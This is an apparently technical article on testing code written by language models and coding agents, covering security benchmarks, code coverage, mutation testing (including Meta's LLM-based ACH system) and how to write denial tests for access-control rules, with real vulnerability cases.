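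Newer models wrote more code that was both working and secure, but every model family still produced some programs that passed the functional tests and failed the security test. Among the newest flagships, with a single attempt, the share of such programs ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the functional tests 94% of the time, so about 30% of its working programs failed the security test.

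Google's models also improved functionally while the gap between their functional and joint scores stayed almost as wide. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the functional score rose from 0.69 to 0.94, and the joint score rose by about the same amount. OpenAI's gap narrowed from 0.30 with GPT-4o to 0.13 with a release after GPT-5, though GPT-5 itself had a slightly narrower gap. The study leaves out Anthropic's Claude because an earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues had covered it on the same tasks. That study also found that the gap had narrowed significantly for Claude and GPT but had not closed.

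Some weaknesses have hardly improved. In nearly every model, most working programs that write to a log let an attacker forge log entries by including a line break in a message, although a single step that removes line breaks would fix this. Other weaknesses came back in newer versions. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's newest small model, was less secure than its predecessor GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weakness types that the researchers compared in detail. The newest flagships of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek tended to implement text search more generally than earlier models did, which allowed an attacker to exhaust the computer's resources. Functional tests would not reveal any of these changes.

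The programming library can matter as much as the model. Several tasks required a program to verify the signature on a token. In Go, 73% of the working programs did this insecurely, typically by accepting signing algorithms they should have rejected. In Python the share was 4%, because the Python library will not decode a token unless the programmer names the permitted algorithms. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore advise developers to include secure library functions in the material they give a model.

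The tasks have two limitations. CWEval is older than most of the models, so some may have been trained on its tasks, which would exaggerate the improvement. Each task also covers one isolated function, whereas an agent works in a repository where existing code may help or mislead it.

### Whole specifications, agents and industrial cases

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DUALGAUGE*, gave models less to go on. Each of their 307 tasks consists of a description in plain language, with no code outline or function name. A program counts only if it passes every functional test and every security test for its task. The revised version of the study covers ten models and three coding agents. These are some of the results for Python:

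| System | Passed functional tests | Passed security tests | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 38.6% | 34.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.9% | 24.0% | 10.2% |
| Codex agent with GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 50.7% | 24.3% |
| OpenHands agent with GPT-5.4 | 27.3% | 29.6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Code agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.7% | 19.4% | 4.9% |

From these figures, one can calculate that 38% of the GPT-5 programs that passed the functional tests also passed all the security tests, compared with 32% of those that failed a functional test. The corresponding shares are 30% and 21% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 52% and 50% for Codex. Some of the programs that failed a functional test may have passed the security tests only because they do very little. Even so, knowing that a Codex program had passed its functional tests would barely change one's estimate of whether it was secure.

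The functional scores are low partly because the tasks leave so much unspecified. Patir and colleagues examined 15 functional failures by hand. In 14 of them, the underlying calculation was not the problem, but the program returned its result in an unexpected form, for example inside an extra layer of formatting. The security failures were more serious. In nine of ten cases involving input control, the program contained a defence, such as a list of forbidden characters, that did not cover the attack. The agents generally did not notice because their own tests passed. Patir and colleagues caution that the agents had no existing code base or test suite, and may do better with one.

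Telling whether an attack has succeeded can be hard. In one example, two programs receive a request for a file outside the permitted folder, and both return nothing. One rejected the request immediately, while the other accessed the file system first and happened to fail. Patir and colleagues therefore gave a language model a record of what each program had done and asked it to judge whether the defence had worked. Compared with human labels on a mix of functional and security tests, about 91% of the passes it gave were correct, and it passed about 89% of the cases that should have passed. Individual verdicts can therefore be wrong, even though the ranking of the models was stable.

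*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 98 test cases built from vulnerabilities found in Alibaba's internal code. A model must write or repair one function inside a complete project. The functional tests run first, and if the code fails, the model sees the error messages and can try again up to three times. Only code that passes goes on to the security tests. In one case, the function measures the delay to another computer by running the `ping` command. The security tests supply an address with a second command attached that creates a file, then check whether the file exists. If it does, the code fails, even if it handles ordinary addresses correctly. The report gives no scores for any model, so it offers teams a method to use but no evidence yet about how models perform.

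### Authorisation in the security benchmarks

Most of these tests have little to do with Rule 1 of the documents service, that users can read only documents they own. None of the 22 types of weakness in SecCodeBench-V2 is a missing or incorrect authorisation check. The closest are single cases, such as a password written into the code or a malicious website that sends requests in a signed-in user's name. The 12 weaknesses that Santos de Moura and colleagues describe from CWEval don't include an authorisation flaw either. The signature tasks come closest, but they concern authentication, because a valid signature on a token only confirms who is asking.

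Patir and colleagues list access control among the flaws that DualGauge tests for. But its headline scores combine all 90 categories of weakness, so they don't show how often a model lets one user read another's data.

Benchmark designers have a good reason to favour flaws that don't depend on an organisation's access policy. Patir and colleagues chose attacks that should fail in any deployment, so the correct result never depends on the program's purpose. No organisation wants strangers to run commands on its server, but organisations differ on whether an administrator may read a customer's lease. To test the second case, benchmark designers must first invent a policy. A task that consists of one isolated function often has no users or owners to whom a policy could apply.

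Consequently, a gap of 0.13 does not mean that 13% of an agent's functions will have broken access control. The true rate for rule 1 could be higher or lower. The gap does not predict the rate for rule 2 either, because none of the weakness types in SecCodeBench-V2 covers charging a customer twice. The benchmarks do show that many insecure programs pass functional tests, even when the attack is well known and the correct outcome is undisputed. A team has no reason to expect functional tests to work better on a rule specific to its own service.

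### What coverage may be used for

Coverage is still a reliable way to find code that no test has run, whether or not it correlates with correctness or security, because the tool records which code the tests execute. A team should not merge a change if no test has run its authorisation checks.

Branch coverage is also somewhat useful for choosing between models that will write tests for code the team already trusts. The comparison should include several models and average over many functions, as in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Branch coverage takes less computation than mutation testing and, on their evidence, is about as informative for this purpose. It does not help in choosing between two test suites from the same agent.

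Meeting a coverage threshold is not a reason to merge new code written by an agent, because the tests may have copied the code's mistakes, which coverage does not detect. Making coverage the agent's target is worse, because it rewards tests that execute lines regardless of what they assert. Passing functional tests should remain a requirement, since a service that denies users access to their own records is no use to them, but functional tests cannot replace security tests. A team that has security tests should run them on every change. It should also repeat them on the existing tasks when it switches to a new model, because a newer version can reintroduce weaknesses that its predecessor avoided.

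## Assertions, and mutation testing as a measure of them

A test can send a request that triggers a leak and still miss it if its assertions accept the leaked data in the reply. An assertion is strong if it fails on every behaviour the specification forbids and on none that it allows. An assertion can fall short of this by accepting forbidden behaviour, which lets faults through, or by rejecting allowed behaviour, which makes it a false oracle.

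In the earlier test without an assertion, Bob asked for Alice's lease. Suppose the specification requires only that Bob not receive any part of the lease. The table shows whether the test would pass with different assertions, depending on what the service sends him.

| Assertion | Lease with status 200 | Lease with status 403 | No text, status 404 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct outcome* | *fail* | *fail* | *pass* |
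| None | pass | pass | pass |
| `reply.status != 200` | fail | pass | pass |
| `reply.status == 403` | fail | pass | fail |
| `"Lease, flat 4" not in reply.text` | fail | fail | pass |

Only the last assertion gives the correct outcome every time. A service may return 404 so that strangers can't learn which documents exist, and an assertion that requires 403 would reject this harmless reply. But even the last assertion would miss a reply containing half of the lease. The stricter `reply.text == ""` would catch that, although it would also reject a refusal that includes a sentence of explanation. A tester can't decide how strict to be until the specification defines a correct refusal. From here on, we assume that it requires status 403 and an empty text.

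*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) acknowledges that a security test may reject a safe program merely because it works differently. The researchers reduced this risk by trying their tests on secure implementations, which should pass, and on deliberately vulnerable ones, which should fail.

### Early studies of assertions

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) found that larger test suites kill more mutants, whatever their coverage. Zhang and Mesbah (2015), in *Assertions Are Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, suspected that the assertions in those suites were the reason. They assembled 6,700 suites from five Java projects' tests, which contained 24,701 assertions.

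One experiment kept every test but removed some of the assertions at random, so the suites differed only in how much they checked. The number of assertions correlated very strongly with the mutation score (Pearson's r between 0.93 and 0.98). But adding assertions doesn't always help. Developers had written these assertions to check something, whereas an agent could add a hundred copies of `assert reply is not None` and detect almost nothing.

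Zhang and Mesbah also measured assertion coverage, the share of a program's statements that affect a value some assertion checks. It was well below statement coverage, at 59% against 92% for Apache Commons Lang and 30% against 45% for the charting library JFreeChart. Among test suites with equal assertion coverage, statement coverage correlated only weakly to moderately with the share of mutants that assertions killed.

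Some mutants die without any assertion because they crash the program. Assertions accounted for between 28% and 73% of the kills, depending on the project, and crashes for the rest. Crashes are of little help in testing authorisation, because a service can send Alice's lease to Bob without crashing. Shen (2023), in *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques*, notes that when a system grants too much access, it behaves normally and nobody complains. The bank Capital One discovered a breach affecting more than 100 million people four months after the misconfiguration that caused it.

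### Code that nobody would miss

A more drastic way to examine assertions is to delete everything inside a method and see whether any test fails. If tests run the method but none fails after the deletion, the method is "pseudo-tested". *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) gives the example of a class that stores a number, starting at 0. A test adds 6 and asserts that the result is even. Coverage is 100%, but the test would also pass if the `add` method did nothing, because 0 is even.

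Niedermayr and colleagues examined 14 Java projects and found that, on average, 11% of the methods run by unit tests, which exercise small pieces of code, were pseudo-tested. For system tests, which exercise the whole program, the average was 35%. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) repeated the work on 21 projects and found 2,540 pseudo-tested methods among 28,808, or 9%. Every project had some, including those with high coverage.

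In several of their cases, code should refuse an operation, but the tests don't check that it does. In Apache Commons Collections, a certain kind of list should throw an exception when something tries to add an item. The test tried to add one and caught the exception, but it also passed if there was no exception. The fix was one extra line that fails the test if the addition succeeds. In AuthZForce, an engine that makes access-control decisions, 13 of 291 methods were pseudo-tested. One of these should throw an exception if it receives fewer than two arguments. Six tests ran it, but always with enough arguments, so they would all have passed without the check.

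Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 such methods with the developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth the effort of a better test. Niedermayr and colleagues rated methods that validate something as low in severity, because they do little to change how a program runs. That rule is reasonable for a charting library but poor for the documents service, where the ownership check also changes nothing for Alice even though no other check denies Bob access.

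### Mutation testing step by step

Deleting a whole method is an extreme form of mutation testing, which usually makes smaller changes. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the test suite on the original program and make sure that every test passes.
2. Make the mutants by applying mutation operators, which are rules such as "replace `<` with `>`" or "delete a statement".
3. Run the suite on each mutant. Those that it does not kill survive.
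4. Examine the survivors. Each one either reveals a gap in the tests or behaves exactly like the original program.
5. Add tests for the gaps and repeat.

A mutant that behaves like the original is called equivalent, and no correct test can kill it. Ennahbaoui and El Hajji (2013), in *Mutation Analysis for Security*, give an example that looks like this in Python:

```python
def smaller(x, y):
    result = x
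    if y < x:          # mutant: if y < result
        result = y
    return result
```

When the program reaches the comparison, `result` and `x` are always equal, so the change makes no difference. The mutation score leaves such mutants out:

mutation score = K / (M − E)

Here K is the number of killed mutants, M the total number of mutants and E the number of equivalent ones. If a tool makes 50 mutants, of which 5 are equivalent, and the suite kills 36, the score is 36 / 45, or 80%.

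E is difficult to find because no program can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike. Researchers therefore use approximations, which can overstate how good the tests are. Zhang and Mesbah treated every mutant that the developers' full suite did not kill as equivalent. For JFreeChart, this removed about two thirds of 34,635 mutants. Many of them were probably real faults in code that no test ran, since the suite covered only 45% of the statements. The approximation is harmless when comparing parts of one suite with each other, but a team that used it to grade its own tests would always get a score of 100%.

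Computing time is another obstacle, because a tool may generate thousands of mutants and each needs its own run of the tests. Meta (2025) lists this, along with equivalent mutants and faults that no programmer would realistically make, among the reasons mutation testing remained rare in industry after five decades of research.

### Five authorisation mutants

Mutation testing can show how well a suite checks the ownership rule. The secure `read` function refuses any user who is not the document's owner. Suppose that the service also has an `export` function with its own ownership check, and that every request has a `sender` field, which the customer's app fills in with the user's name. `read` ignores this field and relies on the identity established at login, because a user can write anything into a request. The five mutants are:

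1. The ownership check in `read` is gone.
2. The comparison in `read` is the wrong way round (`==` instead of `!=`), so strangers get the document and the owner gets a refusal.
3. `read` compares the owner with `request.sender` instead of the logged-in user.
4. `read` refuses strangers with status 403 but attaches the document.
5. The ownership check in `export` is gone.

The first suite has the two tests from earlier: Alice reads her lease, and a request for a missing document gets status 404. The second adds Bob's request for the lease and asserts status 403. The third adds the remaining lines of this test:

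```python
def test_stranger_is_refused():
    doc = service.store(user="alice", text="Lease, flat 4")

    reply = service.read(user="bob", document=doc)
    assert reply.status == 403
    assert reply.text == ""

    forged = service.read(user="bob", document=doc, sender="alice")
    assert forged.status == 403

    export = service.export(user="bob", document=doc)
    assert export.status == 403
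```

| Mutant | Successful read and missing document | Plus Bob's status | Plus empty text, forged sender and export |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No check | survives | killed | killed |
| 2. Comparison inverted | killed | killed | killed |
| 3. Client's identity trusted | survives | survives | killed |
| 4. Document attached to refusal | survives | survives | killed |
| 5. No check on export | survives | survives | killed |
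| **Mutation score** | **20%** | **40%** | **100%** |

The first suite kills the inverted comparison only because Alice can no longer read her own lease, and it does not test whether Bob can. The same thing happened with the AuthZForce method that should reject calls with too few arguments. The tests killed two of its five ordinary mutants because those two threw the exception on legitimate calls, but the tests would still have passed if the check had been removed. A partial mutation score on an authorisation check may therefore reflect only tests of permitted requests.

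The second suite covers every statement and branch of `read`, yet three of the five mutants survive. In mutant 3, Bob's honest request still gets a refusal, because his app fills in his real name. Only a request with a forged name exposes the fault. In mutant 4, the status is correct, and the leak is in a part of the reply that the test doesn't check. Mutant 5 is in a different function, so tests of `read` cannot reach it, however strong their assertions.

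### Choosing the mutants

A score of 100% means only that the suite killed all the mutants generated. An ordinary tool might delete a check or invert a comparison, but it would be unlikely to produce a mutant that accepts whatever identity the client claims. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023) cites earlier research finding that the standard operators of PIT, a widely used mutation tool for Java, seldom produce security faults. Researchers have therefore designed operators for particular vulnerabilities, and some have generated tests by removing authorisation checks from abstract models of web applications.

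Other researchers mutate the access policy instead of the program. This works when a system keeps its rules in a separate file or database and consults them before each action. Shen reports that Martin and Xie were the first to test access policies this way. Each test is a request, which the policy either permits or denies. A mutant policy might reverse the decision of one rule, and a request kills the mutant if the mutant and the original give different decisions. Martin and Xie's tool searched for such requests automatically.

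Ennahbaoui and El Hajji describe seven operators for policies that turn a permission into a prohibition or the reverse, replace the role or the circumstances in a rule, narrow a rule to a more specific role or action, or add a new rule. In the documents service, the last operator could produce a mutant with a rule that administrators may read every document, which rule 1 forbids. None of the tests above involves an administrator, so this mutant would survive, and the third suite's score would fall from 5 out of 5 to 5 out of 6 (83%).

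They also maintain that these operators never produce equivalent mutants, because each mutant contains different rules from the original. But different rules can produce the same decisions. If two rules both let owners read their documents, removing one may not change any decision. Martin and Xie allowed for this by comparing the decisions of the original and mutated policies across all requests.

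Policy mutation is still in use. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system in which several language models turn written access rules into a graph of who may do what. The researchers tested the system's verifier with eight mutation operators, including one that removes a random permission and one that adds a permission with no basis in the text. The tests exposed a gap in the verifier that the researchers had overlooked.

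### Privacy mutants at Meta

Language models can write mutants for a specific concern, so nobody has to design an operator for it. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) also shows the model the existing tests and instructs it to write a subtle fault that passes them. Given the first suite above, a capable model could delete the ownership check straight away.

Meta has used this approach on its own products with a system called Automated Compliance Hardening (ACH). Foster, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, report on its use between October and December 2024 to prevent privacy faults in products such as Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. An engineer first supplies a description of the concern, which can be vague, or an example of a past fault. Three agents, all running the language model Llama 3.1 70B, then do the following:

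- The first reads a class (a unit of code that groups related methods) with its existing tests, and writes a version containing similar privacy faults. The version must compile and pass the existing tests.
- The second judges whether the faulty version really behaves differently from the original.
- The third writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the faulty version. ACH runs the test on both and keeps it only if it does.

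The first agent's instructions ask for a fault in every method, so one of ACH's mutants can contain several, unlike a conventional mutant.

Foster and colleagues applied ACH to 10,795 classes:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Mutants generated | 31,677 |
| Compiled and passed the existing tests | 9,095 |
| Judged to behave differently from the original | 4,660 |
| New tests that killed a mutant | 571 |

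Of the 571 tests, 277 (49%) did not increase line coverage. They ran lines that other tests had already run, but with different data or stronger assertions. A team that kept only tests that raised coverage would have discarded them, although each caught a fault that no existing test caught. An earlier Meta tool that aimed to increase coverage wrote tests for more of the classes than ACH did (32% against 5.3%) but killed fewer of the mutants (about 2.4% against 15%). The comparison favours ACH, because its tests were written for those mutants, but it does show that pursuing coverage gave little protection against specific faults.

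Engineers from WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140 (73%). The Messenger engineers accepted 90 out of 100 and the WhatsApp engineers 50 out of 91, which Foster and colleagues attribute to the teams' different habits. The engineers thought 36% of the tests they rated were relevant to privacy, but only 9% definitely so. They often accepted the other tests for covering an awkward special case or additional code. The acceptance rate is therefore evidence that the tests were useful, but only weak evidence that they protected privacy.

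The second agent's task was easier than the theory suggests. Of 381 mutants checked by hand, 137 were equivalent, and in 93 cases the first agent had added a comment announcing a fault without changing any code. The second agent alone found 47% of the equivalent mutants. When a simple program first removed the added comments and discarded identical copies, the two together found 96%. An undetected equivalent mutant wastes computing time but never reaches an engineer, because ACH proposes a test only after the test has killed a mutant.

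### Weak checks on exceptional paths

An authorisation refusal is an exceptional path, because most requests are legitimate and the code that refuses the others seldom runs. Language models tend to test such paths poorly. In the earlier coverage results, Shi and colleagues found that models often leave out unusual inputs. In the same study, they used mutation to examine what the tests check. They collected 14,320 tests and excluded those that did not compile or run successfully, which left 10,329.

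The researchers then created mutants by changing one element of a function at a time. They did not count a crash alone as detecting a mutant, so the figures below mostly reflect what the tests' assertions could detect. In Java, a `throw` statement reports an error and a catch block handles it.

| Change to the function | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Catch block emptied | 10.0% |
| Fallback case of a multiple choice emptied | 31.2% |
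| `throw` statement removed | 47.5% |
| Contents of a returned object reset to default values | 32.5% |
| Different type of exception thrown | 62.5% |
| Returned true-or-false value reversed | 89.9% |

In the first three rows, code that the tests never reached counts as undetected, while the last three rows include only code that the tests reached. The figure for returned objects is based on only 163 cases.

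A Java version of `read` might well refuse Bob by throwing an exception. If the models tested it no better than they tested these functions, more than half of the tests would still pass if somebody deleted the refusal. Some tests accept any exception. Such a test would pass if the service crashed on Bob's request for an unrelated reason, and the team would mistake the crash for a working ownership check.

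An ordinary mutation score might not reveal the problem. In the configuration that Shi and colleagues used, PIT produced mutants for only 1.4% of the `throw` statements. A test suite can therefore score well on the rest of the code when almost no `throw` statements have been mutated, so a team that relies on mutation testing should check that its tool mutates them.

### A perfect score on a vulnerable program

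Every mutant so far began as working code, which somebody then damaged. Mutation testing is much less useful when the original is already wrong. The insecure version of `read`, for example, has no ownership check to delete or invert. A tool could still make these five mutants:

| Change to the insecure function | Test that kills the mutant |
|---|---|
| `is None` becomes `is not None` | Alice's read |
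| Check for a missing document deleted | Missing document (the function crashes) |
| Status 404 becomes 200 | Missing document |
| Status 200 becomes 500 | Alice's read |
| Text of the document left out | Alice's read |

The two original tests kill all five mutants, so the mutation score is 100%, the same as the coverage, even though Bob can still read Alice's lease. On the secure function, the same two tests kill only one of the five authorisation mutants.

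Making a mutant that adds code does not solve this problem if we rely on the score alone. Suppose a language model makes a mutant by adding the missing ownership check to the insecure function. The two tests still pass, so the mutant survives. To kill it, a test would have to pass on the original and fail on the mutant, and the obvious candidate is a test asserting that Bob can read Alice's lease. Adding that test would raise the score, but the test suite would then require the vulnerable behaviour. A person who looked at the surviving mutant might realise that the original was at fault.

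ACH has the same limitation by design, because its tests must pass on the existing code and so can only guard against future faults. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls these hardening tests, as opposed to catching tests, which reveal a fault in the code under review. If ACH wrote a test asserting that the insecure `read` refuses Bob, the test would fail and ACH would discard it.

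Meta has since begun to look at the discarded tests. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) treats a test as a possible catch if it fails on a proposed change but passes on the previous version. This could detect an agent removing an existing ownership check. It doesn't help when the agent has written `read` for the first time, because there is no earlier version for the test to pass on.

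Asking a language model to supply the expected result doesn't solve the problem if the model can see the faulty code. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that a model was less likely to recognise a correct assertion when the accompanying code was faulty. In one case the model rejected an assertion because the method was "expected" to return −2, which was what the code returned. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a later study in which fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when models wrote tests from faulty code.

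The expected result therefore has to come from the specification. Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this with ten real faults from Apache Commons Lang. Five language models wrote checks from a written requirement, without the code or any examples. Their checks agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program's behaviour, though accuracy varied widely between models and faults. The requirements were unusually helpful, because the researchers had written them after comparing the faulty code with its repair. A team testing an agent's new function has no repair to consult, so the checks can be expected to catch a missing rule only if the specification already includes it.

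For the documents service, rule 1 alone establishes that Bob must not receive Alice's lease, whatever the code does. A test based on this rule fails on the insecure function, and the right response is to fix the function rather than the test. Once the function has an ownership check, mutation testing can show whether the tests would detect its removal.

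## Assertions that test authorisation

Rule 1 of the documents service, that users can read only documents they own, is one case of a more general property. Four things determine whether a service should grant a request: the user u, the action a, the object o and the state s of the system when the request arrives. An access policy P gives every combination of the four either "allow" or "deny". The authorisation property is then:

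for every u, a, o and s, the action takes effect only if P(u, a, o, s) = allow

An action takes effect if the service reveals any of the object's data or changes any stored data. The definition includes the state because the right answer can change while the other three stay the same. For example, Alice is allowed to read her lease today, but not after she deletes it or her login expires.

*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, in which an application has broken access control if its code allows at least one request that its policy denies. The property above refers to effects because a service can correctly refuse a request and still leak data. One of the earlier authorisation mutants refused Bob with status 403 but included Alice's lease in the response. The property does not cover wrongful refusals, which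 Liu and colleagues count as a separate defect called over-restriction.

### Checking every access

A single unguarded route violates the property. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called for complete mediation, in which the system checks every access to every object. This includes access during start-up, recovery and maintenance, so a backup job or support tool in the documents service must check access just as `read` does.

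They also recommended that a system refuse by default and grant access only where a rule permits it. A mistake in such a system usually locks out somebody who should have access, and that person complains. If the system instead lists the cases to refuse, a mistake lets somebody in, and nobody may notice.

There are two main kinds of forbidden request. In a horizontal violation, a user accesses objects belonging to another user with the same privileges, as when Bob reads Alice's lease. In a vertical violation, a user performs an action reserved for a higher role, as when Bob suspends Alice's account.

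Code that checks a user's role may still fail to check whose data the user is requesting. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54641* describes such a flaw in OpenRemote, a system that divides its users into realms. The functions that changed user profiles checked that the profile belonged to the administrator's own realm, but three functions that read profiles checked only that the caller was an administrator. An administrator of one realm could therefore read the profile of any user in any other.

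Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, can miss these flaws too. NVISO's *Integrating Abuse Case Scenarios to Improve Authorization Testing* (2025) observes that they often concentrate on technical weaknesses. Finding authorisation flaws takes manual effort and an understanding of what the application is for.

### Four assertions in a denial test

A denial test makes a forbidden request and asserts that the service refuses it without effect. Suppose Bob tries to delete Alice's lease:

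```python
def test_stranger_cannot_delete():
    doc = service.store(user="alice", text="Lease, flat 4")
    before = database.snapshot()

    reply = service.delete(user="bob", document=doc)
    assert reply.status == 403
    assert reply.text == ""
    assert database.snapshot() == before

    control = service.delete(user="alice", document=doc)
    assert control.status == 200
```

The first three assertions follow from the property. The service must refuse the request, the reply must contain none of the document's data, and the stored data must be the same as before. The fourth shows that the refusal was about Bob. Each detects a fault that the others can miss:

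| Fault | Assertion that fails |
|---|---|
| The service sends the document and reports success | Status is 403 |
| The service attaches the document to a refusal | Text is empty |
| The service deletes the document and then checks the owner | Database is unchanged |
| The request would have failed for anybody | Alice's request succeeds |

The third fault is easy to overlook because Bob still receives a correct refusal. Khan (2026), in *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, found steps in an insecure order among the flaws in AI-written server programs. The test takes its snapshot directly from the database, since a faulty service might also misreport what it has stored. If the service logs refused requests, the snapshot should leave out the log, which is supposed to change.

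The fourth assertion guards against mistakes in the test itself. If a service answers forbidden requests with status 404, a test that misspells the address of the delete function also gets 404, and without a control it would always pass. Requiring 403 catches the misspelling but not every such mistake. For example, Bob might receive 403 because the test didn't activate his account. The control should therefore be identical to the forbidden request except for the user.

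Sometimes the policy permits nobody to make the request. For example, if even Alice may not read a document she has deleted, no permitted user can act as the control. The test can instead have Alice read the document successfully, delete it, and then try to read it again.

A repair needs the same two kinds of test. Liu and colleagues collected 46 real access-control flaws and paired each with a program that exploits it and another that tests legitimate use. A repair counts only if it stops the exploit and legitimate use still works. Language models given one attempt repaired 38% of the flaws on average, even with a description of the flaw. Claude Code, the best agent, repaired 79%. An agent's statement that it has fixed an authorisation flaw is therefore not enough to justify merging the fix.

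### Sixty cells

Writing denial tests one at a time makes it hard to see which are missing. A table of the policy solves this, since every cell needs a test. For the documents service, five kinds of user, six operations and two document states give 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 cells.

Rule 1 covers only reading, in its various forms. Suppose the specification also allows owners to delete their documents, allows only administrators to transfer a document to a new owner (for example, when an employee leaves), and forbids any operation on a deleted document.

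| User | Document | Read | List | Search | Export | Delete | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | live | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Another user | live | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Administrator | live | no | no | no | no | ? | yes |
| Not signed in | live | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Owner with expired login | live | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Any of the five | deleted | no | no | no | no | no | no |

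The last row represents 30 cells. Altogether there are 6 permitted cells, 53 forbidden cells and one that the specification does not settle: whether an administrator may delete a customer's document. "Administrator" here means an administrator who does not own the document. Every column has at least one "yes" for a live document, so every operation has a user who can serve as the control.

The table includes both kinds of violation. Bob reading Alice's lease is a horizontal violation, and Alice transferring her own lease is a vertical one, because she owns the document but lacks the role required to transfer it.

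A short program can run all the tests from the table:

```python
for who, operation, state in product(USERS, OPERATIONS, STATES):
    expected = POLICY[who, operation, state]
    check(who, operation, state, expected)
```

For a "no", `check` sets up a fresh service and makes all four assertions. For a "yes", it asserts that the operation works. A missing cell stops the program with an error. A question mark should do the same, so that nobody can merge the code until someone has made the decision.

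The table replaces the 9,990,000 forbidden pairs of user and document with a few representative pairs. This is reasonable only if the service treats all users of one kind alike. The visitor with no identity described earlier, who could read documents whose owner had closed their account, fits none of these kinds. A tester who thinks of such a case can add a row for it.

### Lists, searches and exports

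Unlike a "no" under "Read", a "no" under "List" or "Search" means that Bob's request should succeed with status 200 but must not return any of Alice's documents. Bob should also own a document that does appear in the results. Otherwise an empty list would pass the test even if listing were broken.

Long lists usually arrive in pages, and the service may check ownership when it builds the first page but not the later ones. If a page holds 20 documents, the test needs more than 20 and must follow the links to the end:

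```python
found = {doc for page in all_pages(user="bob") for doc in page}
assert found == bobs_documents
```

Requiring equality detects both another user's document in Bob's list and a document of his own that the service has left out.

An export may take two requests, one to start it and another to collect the file, and both need a check. Open Event Server, a program for organising events, did not require a login to export a group's members or to use the route that reports on the export task. CraftedSignal's *Open Event Server Authentication Bypass for Member Roster Export (CVE-2026-63101)* (2026) reports that anyone could combine the two to obtain the members' names, email addresses and roles. A denial test for exports should therefore include Bob trying to collect a file that Alice requested.

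Developers can easily forget a filter when they write a search. According to *CVE-2026-23721* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, the project-management program OpenProject should have shown a group's members only to users with permission to view members in one of that group's projects. Instead, users with that permission in any project could list every group and its members. A test with a user who had no permissions would have passed despite the flaw. To catch it, the test needed a user who had the permission only in a project the group didn't belong to.

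A search filter also caused a disruptive leak in academic publishing. Many machine-learning conferences run peer review on OpenReview, which normally hides reviewers' names from authors. Its *OpenAPI definition*, a reference for programmers, lists a `group` filter that returns the profiles of everyone in a group, such as the reviewers of a paper. Atoms' *The OpenReview / ICLR 2026 Identity Leak* (2025) quotes OpenReview's explanation that searches with this filter returned identities without proper authorisation checks.

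On 27 November 2025, the organisers of the ICLR conference learned of the flaw, and OpenReview repaired it about an hour later. By then somebody had collected the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (who oversee the reviews) for more than 10,000 submissions, 45% of the conference's total. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers restored the reviews to their state before the discussion period and assigned a new area chair to every paper. ICLR later found in a retrospective that the flaw had entered the system three weeks before the data was taken.

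None of these accounts attributes the flaw to AI-written code. The necessary test, simple in hindsight, is to search for a paper's reviewers from the account of one of its authors and assert that the reply contains no names. But a tester would have to think of trying the filter, since testing the profile search with an ordinary name would never use it.

HotCRP, another peer-review system, had a similar breach in January 2026. In *Security notice 202601*, Kohler (2026) reports that an attacker downloaded about 500 papers by other authors. Attackers could not choose which submission they received, so an assertion that looks only for the requested document might miss a flaw like this. A safer test puts a distinctive marker, such as `ALICE-7Q2`, in each user's documents and asserts that no reply to Bob contains another user's marker.

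### Identities that the client supplies

The table assumes that the service correctly identifies which kind of user is making the request. If it accepts whatever identity the request claims, Bob can gain the access listed in the owner's row. The forged `sender` field in the earlier mutation example was one case of this. A service can also make this mistake by treating knowledge of an identifier as proof of identity.

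The security firm Sygnia found this flaw in an application that a financial institution had built largely with Claude. *Sygnia finds AI onboarding flaw exposing client data* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the institution managed $2 billion in client assets. People could start applying for an account, leave and return later. They had no password yet, so the service restored their progress by issuing a temporary token. Anyone who supplied an applicant's identifier could get a token for that applicant, according to The Next Web's *The AI wrote every security control. It skipped the question underneath*. The token gave access to the applicant's Social Security number, payment details and identity documents, and to the records of any co-applicants.

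Claude had planned many security controls, including token expiry, rate limits, an audit log and detection of suspicious activity, but none established whether the person making the request was the applicant. Each control could still have passed its own test, and the tests could have covered all of the code.

The Next Web cautions that nobody can check the details because Sygnia did not name its client, and that Sygnia announced a new commercial service on the same day. The mistake is a known one. Wiz found that Base44, a platform where people build applications by describing them to an AI, let anyone create a verified account for a private application by supplying its identifier, which was not secret.

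Sygnia recommends tests which prove that one applicant cannot obtain access for another. Such a test must give the attacker the real identifier of the other applicant's document. With a made-up identifier, the test would show only that the service cannot find a document that does not exist. Developers sometimes rely on identifiers being long and random, but an attacker may find them in web addresses, emails and logs.

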